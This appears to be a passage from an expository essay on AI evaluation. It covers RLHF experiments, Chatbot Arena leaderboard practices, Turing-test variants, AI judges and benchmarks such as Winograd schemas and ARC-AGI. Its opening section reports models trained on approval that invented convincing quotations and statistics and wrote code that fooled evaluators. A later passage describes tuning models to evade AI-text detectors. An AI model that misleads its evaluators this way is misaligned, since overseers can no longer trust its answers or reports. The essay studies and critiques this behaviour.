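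| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' answers more correct, but people approved of them more often and accepted many more of the wrong ones. When the reward was based on verdicts about arguments, evaluators of the reading task were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. The evaluators spent at least as long checking the trained models' work, so laziness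 doesn't explain the result.

The reading experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

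They repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, but gave both models the full text, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the new model but cut the text again, accuracy barely improved, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

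This removes most of the support that the reading task gave to the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The programming result is better supported but still uncertain, because the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests on people. They don't dispute the general risk, and they say that training on user feedback has already caused the problem in real products.

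The original experiment is still useful as a study of what happens when the scorer can't check the facts. The model couldn't earn approval by being right, so it got better at sounding right, and human evaluators were fooled. According to the follow-up, the original paper's first author defended the missing text by saying that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Leaving out text is an odd way to train a reading assistant, but it puts the scorer in a position close to that of a judge in an imitation test, who can't find out whether a witness really had a burrito for lunch and can only assess whether the answer sounds like something a person would say.

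### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena puts public pressure on developers to build systems that win over judges. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one system beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. This formula works like the item response formula for benchmarks, with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. Visitors keep bringing new requests, so there is no fixed answer key to leak. By 2025, companies and journalists treated the ranking as a standard measure of progress.

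Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. On the site's scale, that error would imply that the model beats an exact copy of itself 53 per cent of the time. This is regressional Goodhart again, and new votes on the chosen version would correct it, as new participants did for the persona prompt in San Diego. New votes would not remove an advantage that came from real differences between the versions,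 including one gained by learning to please visitors without becoming more useful.

The Meta model that did well on the site was an experimental version that the company had tuned for conversation, not the one that the public could download. The public version ranked far lower when the site later tested it.

Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the visitors' requests and votes, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received less than a third. In their experiments, raising the data's share of the training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the site, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

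Some of that gain may be real progress, since a model that has learned what people ask for can serve them better. Any part that reflects the tastes of this site's visitors won't carry over to other users, and ratings from the same visitors can't separate the two. Most of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the site's organisers disputed parts of the analysis. Either way, the study's main recommendations would be worth following, including publishing every score, with no option to withdraw one, and limiting each company to about three private versions at a time.

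### Pleasing people and passing as one

Like the judges in an imitation test, reward models, hurried evaluators and Arena voters rely on signs of quality that are easier to produce than the quality itself, and a system optimised enough for their approval will learn to produce those signs. But these studies don't show that companies have been training chatbots to pass for human. People who rate an assistant usually know that it is a machine, and they want it to be clear, thorough and polite. Those qualities can give it away in an imitation test.

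Approval training therefore often makes a model sound less like a person. Gao and colleagues noticed that heavily optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. GPT-4o, which had extensive training of this kind, did no better than ELIZA when it played without a persona. Much of the San Diego prompt seems meant to suppress an assistant's habits. Its instructions are to keep answers short, leave out punctuation, and show little knowledge.

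A developer could also train a model directly on judges' verdicts, which would make the comparison with reward models much closer. The San Diego experiments produced about 1,400 verdicts, fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much. A popular guessing game like the one AI21 Labs ran could collect enough verdicts in a day, though each verdict in that game concerned a single witness.

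## Should imitation tests be made stricter, kept for other purposes or retired?

Researchers have made the imitation test harder by running it in a less widely spoken language, asking machines to imitate one particular person, and replacing typing with speech. Under the terms of a 2002 bet, each judge gets two hours with every witness. Some of these changes lower the machines' scores. But a lower score doesn't always reveal more about what a machine can do, because a test can become harder by checking details that have little to do with ability, such as whether a voice pauses to breathe.

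### Passing as a Finn

The best-known passes were in English, with judges in the United States. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test in Finnish, with a preregistered prediction that judges would beat chance. The prediction was reasonable because language models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

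Thirty-six people completed the experiment, each playing both judge and witness. The judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and recorded a guess, a confidence rating and a reason. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes but covered only about five questions on average. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count, so the model passed, contrary to the prediction.

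The experiment had so few games that it could easily have missed a real ability to spot the machine. Segersven and Henttonen subtract the wrong verdicts from the right ones and divide by the total, which gives 0.03, where guessing would give 0. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges who always committed to an answer would be right 68 per cent of the time.

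The judges' reasons are more informative than the fact that the machine passed. In 23 of the 178 question-by-question assessments, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. Only 2 of these assessments were right and 15 were wrong, usually because the machine had written the colloquial answer. In older imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable way to identify an outsider. Here, the assessments based on language had a ratio of −0.35, while the other 120 had a combined ratio of about 0.14. The judges could apparently detect some differences, but they lost this advantage because they were mistaken about what machines can write.

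The experiment also helps to show how much of the credit for a pass belongs to the model and how much to the researchers. The San Diego researchers wrote the persona prompt themselves, while those in Finland described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It came up with a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions, and avoids lists and "continual friendly validation". This resembles the San Diego persona, which suggests that a newer model can work out much of what GPT-4.5 had to be told. However, the San Diego prompt had been public for about a year, so the model may have learnt from it. The researchers in Finland also helped the model by telling it how long the human's answer was, so that it could match the length.

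Segersven and Henttonen don't regard the result as a measure of intelligence. They draw on two decades of sociological research that uses imitation games to study whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group. On this view, passing takes competence, because members learn much of what they know by taking part in the group's life. An earlier test among rock climbers exposed a weakness in the model, which got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

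Running the same imitation test in many communities could show where models are fluent and where they are not, which a single test in English can't do. The score would still depend on the judges' beliefs as well as the model's competence.

### Passing as someone in particular

In most imitation tests, a machine tries to pass for any plausible person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge knows the person being imitated. The judge chats with that person and an impersonator for up to ten minutes, then says which is which. All three discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid questions that would make the game trivial, such as what the judge gave the person for their last birthday.

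The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends and no machine. Judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing.

They then built an impersonator of the paper's lead author with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It had an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, the results of a personality test, a description of his writing style, and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the software retrieved the 50 archive passages that best matched the conversation. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part without knowing that one player was a machine.

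In ten rounds, the machine competed with a friend who was imitating the author, and judges took the machine for the author seven times. In another 20 rounds, it competed with the author himself, and judges picked him 13 times. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance. If judges really do pick the author 65 per cent of the time, confirming it would take about 85 rounds. The author was answering two chats at once in the 20 rounds he played, which may have made him seem less like himself.

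Judges in this game could barely tell their friends apart even when everyone was human, and a bigger experiment wouldn't fix that. The game also had no deliberately poor impersonator to test whether judges could catch one, whereas ELIZA's losses in San Diego showed that the judges there could catch a weak machine. If a future machine reached 50 per cent, the reason might be that ten minutes of talk about an elephant reveals little about who is speaking. Allowing personal questions would make the game more sensitive, but its results would then depend heavily on what the archive happened to contain.

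When judges did notice something wrong, the machine had often overdone the resemblance. It used too many emojis, and it said "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, when the author tends to say it at the end. It also failed to push back when a friend called it incompetent, and it didn't take up a reference to New Orleans, where the author had been on a bachelor party. The last two failures involve social judgement and the use of memory, so the game tests more than style. But a far more capable system without the archive would do worse, so the score is a poor guide to general ability.

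### Speech

Machines clearly failed only the spoken variant. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking with nine systems that listen and reply aloud, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most conversations lasted between 20 and 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people listened to recordings and said whether the second speaker was human, making 2,968 judgements by September 2025.

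Listeners took the machines for human only 7 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. The researchers had even made the test easier for the machines to pass by discarding recordings in which a system said it was a machine, and by removing many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems couldn't imitate.

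Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 features to find out what distinguished the machines from humans. The systems scored close to humans on logical coherence and on remembering what had been said, although a conversation of under a minute doesn't test memory very hard. They did much worse on rhythm, stress, hesitation, breathing sounds and emotional expression. They also agreed, apologised and thanked too much. When a speaker mentioned a five-day trip around Korea, a system might call it an "absolutely amazing" choice.

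The spoken version can separate machines from people again, at least for the systems available in 2025. But most of the faults it detected were in delivery. A developer could raise a system's score by adding convincing breaths and hesitations, without improving its understanding, just as a typing delay helps in a written test. The spoken test is therefore useful to people who build voice assistants, but it doesn't restore a measure of intelligence.

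The format was also easy in one important respect, because listeners heard finished recordings and couldn't ask questions to probe what the systems knew. A live conversation would test more, and a machine might do better or worse in it.

### Two hours with each judge

If short conversations reward style, longer ones might force judges and machines to deal with substance. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

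Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours apiece. That adds up to 24 hours of questioning. The judges then label each candidate human or machine and rank all four from least to most human. The computer has to clear two hurdles:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

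A committee picks the judges, who don't have to be experts. The candidates are allowed to invent life stories, so a judge can't identify the computer just by asking about its childhood.

Unlike a five-minute chat, a two-hour test would give the judge time to teach the witness an unfamiliar game and then play it, or to return to an earlier story and look for contradictions. To pass, a machine would need to learn, reason and keep track of a long conversation. Of the stricter versions, this one comes closest to making the test a measure of ability again, although like any imitation test, it can't measure ability beyond the human level.

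The bet is less demanding statistically. If each judge independently has a probability q of calling the computer human, the computer clears the first hurdle with probability 3q² − 2q³. A computer that fools 30 per cent of judges in general would clear it 22 per cent of the time, and one that fools 70 per cent would fail 22 per cent of the time. Longer interviews make each verdict more informative, but three verdicts are a very small sample. The rules require at least three rounds of interviews per session but do not say how to combine them.

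Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money, and a single pass would win him the bet. No session appears to have settled it so far. He has been stricter than some organisers of these contests. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he refused to count Eugene Goostman's success and expected a long period of dubious claims. Barnett (2020) posted the question on the forecasting website Metaculus as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and forecasters there have given Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. Their forecast is about the next few years and doesn't show that any existing system could pass.

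The available experiments provide little evidence about how a two-hour test would go. GPT-5 and Llama still passed in the 15-minute games in San Diego, but no published test of a current model has combined long interviews with skilled judges. The blog post *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* suggests even longer conversations, lasting a week or a month.

### Can software do the judging?

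Another way to make the test stricter is to replace the human judge with a machine. The idea goes back to 1996, when Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which a machine has to tell people from machines. The machine would pass if it judged as well as people do, which Watt took as a sign that it understood minds in a similar way.

Software has since done both much better and much worse than people. In the speech study, Li and colleagues gave nine general-purpose AI models 430 recordings, including a third kind of conversation in which text-to-speech software read a script aloud.

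| Judge | Human conversations recognised | AI systems caught | Scripted synthetic speech caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 84% | 64% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 27% | 1% | 41% |
| Average of nine AI models | 62% | 40% | 31% | 45% |
| Specially trained judge | 95% | 97% | 93% | 96% |

The AI models performed close to chance, although their average score was only 45 per cent. Two-thirds of the recordings contained a machine, so a judge who said "machine" every time would have scored 67 per cent, whereas many of the models had a strong tendency to call everything human. If human and machine recordings counted equally, the models would average about 49 per cent and people about 72.

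Software did far better on text. Hager and colleagues found that GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of text from language models, was right on 89 per cent of the San Diego transcript pairs. Among general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 76. Several smaller or older models did no better than guessing.

Part of the difference between the studies comes from the format. A judge who has to choose between two transcripts can't call both of them human, so a general bias towards one answer distorts the result less. A comparison also gives the judge more information. GPTZero was right 77 per cent of the time on single conversations. Under the normal-curve assumptions used to calculate d′, a judge with that accuracy should get about 86 per cent of pairs right, which accounts for most of the rise from 77 to 89 per cent.

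The kind of evidence also matters. In the speech recordings, the machines' words made sense and the clues were mostly in the sound. General-purpose models had apparently not learnt to use those clues. Li and colleagues trained one such model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to predict people's ratings of the 18 features and then to base its verdict on them. Its accuracy rose from 42 to 96 per cent. When they trained it only on the labels "human" and "machine", it reached 57 per cent and missed 90 per cent of the synthetic speech, a type absent from the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the simple AI judges that beat people on most tasks also depended on training with labelled examples.

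An AI judge can be accurate with some witnesses and not others. GPTZero detected ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, presumably because ELIZA's canned phrases don't resemble the output of a language model, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 detected it every time. But the persona prompt that fooled people also made these two models less accurate, while GPTZero's accuracy held steady. When witnesses had a persona, accuracy fell from 96 to 59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, from 93 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 69 to 40 per cent for people.

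GPT-4.5 with its persona fooled people but not the AI-text detector GPTZero. It still passes by Turing's standard, because he asked about human judges. The difference that people missed matters a great deal if the test is meant to help prevent fraud, since a detector could warn someone who would otherwise be taken in. It matters much less if the test is meant to assess intelligence, because a tendency to choose predictable words doesn't show that a machine can't think.

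Making software the official judge would also give developers a fixed target. They could train a model until the software stopped flagging it, which might not make the model more like a person in any way that people care about. Hager and colleagues withheld their detailed analysis of the judges' errors for this reason. The best of their AI judges may already have had an advantage over the models they judged, because they were released later and may have been trained on those models' writing.

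### The case for retiring the test

On 2 October 2025, the Royal Society in London held a meeting to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. The programme, *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025), referred to "a new Turing Test that is fit for the future", but many of the speakers preferred to drop the old one. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports agreement that the test had become an unhelpful distraction, and The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* describes the experts' verdict as fairly unanimous.

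The most common argument was that people are too easy to fool. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled that his friend Joseph Weizenbaum was shocked when ordinary people formed delusions about ELIZA after very brief use. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that today's chatbots exploit the same weakness on a much larger scale, and that society is making enormous bets on them partly because they seem human.

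This is a good argument against trusting a chatbot just because it seems intelligent. It is weaker against a three-party test, since most judges in San Diego rejected ELIZA. With GPT-4.5, they made the more specific mistake of assuming that a machine would sound like a polite assistant. The Finnish judges made a similar mistake about slang. People can correct these beliefs, but the new ones may go out of date just as quickly.

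Marcus also said that "imitation is not the essence of intelligence". Few defenders of the test would disagree, since they usually treat a pass as evidence of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. The results of the stricter tests strengthen his point. If a machine can pass by overusing slang or fail by breathing wrongly, the score depends on too many things besides intelligence to be good evidence either way.

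Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, argued that nobody should treat Turing's paper as a protocol, because it contains seven different imitation games by her count and he was joking for much of it. This is a reason not to appeal to Turing's authority, but a test can be useful even if its inventor meant it as a joke. She also called the test irrelevant because language models are "just sequence prediction machines". Rapaport's reply to arguments of this type is that, if asked what he is doing, he could truthfully answer "firing neurons", but he is also writing an essay. Knowing how a system works at the lowest level isn't enough to tell what it can do.

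Kay proposed that scientific papers should have a half-life, and thought that Turing's needed a fairly short one. But the speakers were not a representative sample of the field. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, an attendee's account, notes that most came from universities and that William Isaac of Google DeepMind was the only corporate representative on the final panel.

Some speakers wanted to replace not only the test but also the question of whether a machine is intelligent. According to the same account, the philosopher Shannon Vallor urged people to ask instead "what exactly does the machine do?" The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt wondered whether new tests should check for robustness, truth and reasoning. Briefly's *AI language models killed the Turing test* quotes a related proposal to "figure out the kind of AI we want, and test for those things".

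Testing directly for what people want from a system has two advantages. A test of whether a medical system gives correct advice can measure performance above the human level, and the system doesn't have to pretend to be human to pass. But a company, a patient and a regulator may want different things from the same system, and somebody has to decide which of them to measure. Each new test would also be a proxy, so developers could optimise for it as they have for others. These problems are still easier to deal with than those of the imitation test, because people who disagree about what they want can at least write separate tests.

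One question in the same proposal is what kinds of systems people don't want. An obvious candidate is a machine that can pass as a person, and researchers would need an imitation test to measure that ability.

### The case for keeping it

Some defenders think that passing is still evidence of intelligence. In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Their first piece of evidence is GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate, which they give in the opening (reproduced in Conffab, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026).

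Their conclusion may be right, but the 73 per cent win rate does little to support it. Without the persona prompt, the same model won only 36 per cent of its games. If a high win rate showed human-level intelligence, the low one should count against it, but nobody thinks the prompt, a page of instructions about slang, doubled the model's intelligence. Evidence that a system can solve difficult problems in many fields would support the conclusion much more directly. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary also shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which has its own meaning.

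People who dismiss the pass can expect to be accused of moving the goalposts. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarises the writer Deni Ellis Béchard's argument that an observer from 1995 might have considered today's AI superhuman. The accusation is fair when someone promised to accept a pass as proof and then changed their mind after a machine passed. It doesn't apply to Hayes and Ford, who rejected the test in 1995, when no machine was close to passing. It is also reasonable to think less of a test after learning that a machine can pass it mostly with small talk.

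*Why I still think Turing's insight matters* defends the broader principle that behaviour is the only standard anyone has for deciding whether something thinks. Scientists know which internal structures to look for only because they first found them in creatures that behaved intelligently, so even the critics who would rather look inside the system rely on behaviour. People consider an octopus intelligent because of what it does, though its nervous system is very unlike a human's. This is a strong reason to keep testing behaviour, but it isn't a reason to prefer five minutes of chat, which the post calls a very weak form of the test.

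Rapaport defends Turing's question differently. He thinks Turing wanted to know how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, not what intelligence is. To explain why people now disagree, he borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In "friendly conversation", an ordinary person talks with a system and doesn't notice or care that it differs from a human. In "aggressive probing", an expert looks for what is missing. Rapaport says language models pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

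Rapaport's list of what an expert should look for has 18 items, including making plans, acting without a prompt, revising beliefs and caring about truth. Some items have dated quickly, as he expected, and he concedes that models may already do things he says they can't. A bigger problem is that aggressive probing hardly counts as an imitation test. Rapaport's expert compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human who has most or all of these features, and many real people would fall short. He admits, for instance, that people also struggle to overcome their biases. An expert who works through such a list is giving an exam that the machine could take without pretending to be human.

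The better argument for keeping the test is that imitation matters for its own sake. Jones and Bergen value it as a measure of deception and of what they call substitutability, which is whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. A fixed set of questions can't measure this well, because a real person reacts, becomes suspicious and tries something else. The objections about intelligence mostly don't apply here, because a machine that deceives people with slang and missing full stops has still deceived them.

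A test designed for this purpose would differ from Turing's. The two-party version is more realistic because a victim of fraud seldom has a real person available for comparison, though it is weaker evidence that a machine is indistinguishable from a human. Judges who know they are in a test are also more suspicious than most people are in daily life. Wellyanto and colleagues make this point about their impersonator, which needed only a message archive, a personality test and a self-description, with no extra training of the model. An organiser could run some games with no warning and others after a short lesson, or give some judges a detector, and measure how much each precaution helps. In the Finnish results, people who trusted colloquial language were wrong far more often than right, so the lesson should probably warn against relying on it.

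## How long did puzzle and exam replacements last?

Researchers began writing puzzles and exams to replace the imitation test years before a machine passed it. They wanted to measure ability instead of how well a machine could persuade a judge, so they used questions with right answers. Most of the best-known replacements have since saturated too, one of them within six months.

### Pronouns instead of conversation

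The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the Turing test depends on deception. A machine has to invent personal details such as its height and parents, and it can make a joke or change the subject when it can't answer a question. They wanted a test that would let a machine show it was thinking without pretending to be a person.

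Their questions ask what a pronoun refers to. In one, the machine reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. A pair of sentences like these, which differ in only a word or two but have different answers, is called a *Winograd schema*, after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in his doctoral thesis.

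Evasion doesn't help, because the machine can only pick one of two answers. Simple tricks don't help either. A program that always picks the first object gets one half of each pair right and the other half wrong, so if the organisers choose one half of each pair at random, it can expect to score 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Levesque and colleagues thought that statistics from a large collection of text would not help much, since the two alternative words in a good pair appear in similar contexts. A program would have to work out that things fail to fit when they are too big or their container is too small.

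For several years, programs seemed unable to pass the Winograd Schema Challenge. Under the rules in Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz's *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a program needed at least 90 per cent to win a prize. The organisers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge* by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, gives the best qualifying score at the only contest, in July 2016, as 58 per cent, so nobody reached the final.

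Scores then rose quickly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the history for the standard set of 273 sentences. The first program to beat chance on the whole set reached 57.1 per cent in 2018. Another reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019, and a third 90.1 per cent that November. People scored about 92 per cent in one study.

The two programs from 2019 were language models trained on enormous amounts of text, the approach Levesque and colleagues had expected to fail. The more successful one was also trained on about 40,000 similar sentences that its developers had paid online workers to write.

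### The verdict of the test's own advocates

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to design the challenge, co-wrote a retrospective on its defeat. Another co-author was Vid Kocijan, who had built the program that scored 72.5 per cent. They concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

Some of the questions were faulty because word associations gave away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose "roof" just because the word often occurs with "repaired". An earlier study had found 37 such sentences among the 273. These can't explain the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent. To reach 90.1 per cent, it would also need to get about 89 per cent of the other sentences right.

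The more serious mistake was to assume that a machine had to solve the problem as people do. People use common sense to interpret the trophy sentence, so the designers took a correct answer as a sign of common sense. But models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick the right explanation for it. Elazar and colleagues, whose work the obituary discusses, also found that scores dropped significantly when they made the marking stricter and corrected for flaws in the questions and training.

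Several people had predicted this. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract "clever tricks" for one narrow kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his program.

The organisers had hoped that a winning program would have enough common sense to help with planning, diagnosis and understanding stories, but the 2019 programs lacked that common sense. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the outcome to the Turing test, because in both cases a system could exploit weaknesses in the test without having the intelligence the test was meant to detect.

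This is a fair account of what a score of 90 per cent meant in 2019, but it is incomplete. The programs found a loophole in one set of sentences, but they were also early examples of the language models that can now write software and prove theorems. Their success was a sign of a real advance in learning from text, though people were wrong to treat high scores as evidence of common sense. Even in January 2025, most of the leading models that Vendrow and colleagues tested failed the question about the pen and the coffee, which has the same form as a Winograd schema.

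Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of small, similar questions can test common sense, because developers can always collect more questions of the same type and train on them. They suggest asking a machine to carry out a new task from verbal instructions, although this would be harder to mark.

### Intelligence as learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had made a similar complaint about AI testing in general. He dismissed the Turing test because it leaves the measuring to unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence, and he was almost as critical of tests that measure skill.

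Chess illustrates Chollet's argument. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learnt, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill may have come from its programmers, or from far more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime. Chollet says that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Skill gained this way is weak evidence of how the program would cope with something new.

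He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The comparison also has to account for how far the new tasks differ from the practice.

A test based on this definition needs tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. It should also assume very little prior knowledge, or whoever has studied more will have an advantage. Chollet chose to assume what psychologists call *core knowledge*, the basic assumptions that people seem to be born with. For example, objects still exist when hidden, and some objects pursue goals. Core knowledge also includes small numbers and simple geometry.

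### Three versions of ARC

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in a pair might contain a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and the second might show the line continuing until it bounces off the obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule, then draw the second grid for a new example with every cell correct. People average about 30 seconds per task.

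Scores on the test stayed low for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only about 5 per cent in 2024, although it could pass many professional exams.

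Two methods changed this. In the foundation's 2024 contest, the leading programs kept training on each task's examples during the test, and the best score rose to 53.5 per cent. Around the same time, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten models with exactly 98.5 per cent and none with more. This exact tie suggests the models all fail on the same few tasks, which may be ambiguous or have faulty answers.

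ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning. A solver might have to treat small shapes as a key to the colours of larger ones, work out when the key applies, and move the recoloured shapes. People take about five minutes per task. The winning program in the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent, and by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 per cent.

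The foundation has good reason to regard these scores as evidence of a real advance. As of March 2026, language models that did not reason before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, even though they were larger and better trained than GPT-4o. The test had therefore detected something that more training data alone did not provide.

But the foundation also believes that developers' training data now covers both tests, whether on purpose or not. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, then repeat this millions of times. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think gave a hint of such exposure. ARC stores its colours as numbers, and the model's written reasoning correctly translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions did not mention the test or the code. This example doesn't show how many points the exposure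 added, but it does mean that a high score is no longer evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar puzzles, which the test was meant to measure.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on cells. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen.

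The score depends on how many actions the player takes, and not just on whether it wins. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A machine that completed only the easy opening level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would therefore score 6.7 per cent.

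At launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, so they were mostly failing the opening levels or wasting many actions on them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the failures that spring. In the game cd82, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 misidentified another game as Breakout. Sometimes a model won a level despite having a mistaken theory of the game, then applied that theory to the next level.

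Scores then rose even faster than they had on the Winograd schemas. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent two weeks later. GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 had a perfect score by 17 November.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent only under some conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra, a version of GPT-6, in two harnesses. A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and repeated attempts during a test.

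The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
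| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting, far more than it scored at the highest setting without the adapter. Any claim about how good GPT-6 is at ARC-AGI-3 therefore has to specify the harness. Similarly, GPT-4.5's win rate in the imitation test depended on whether it had the persona prompt.

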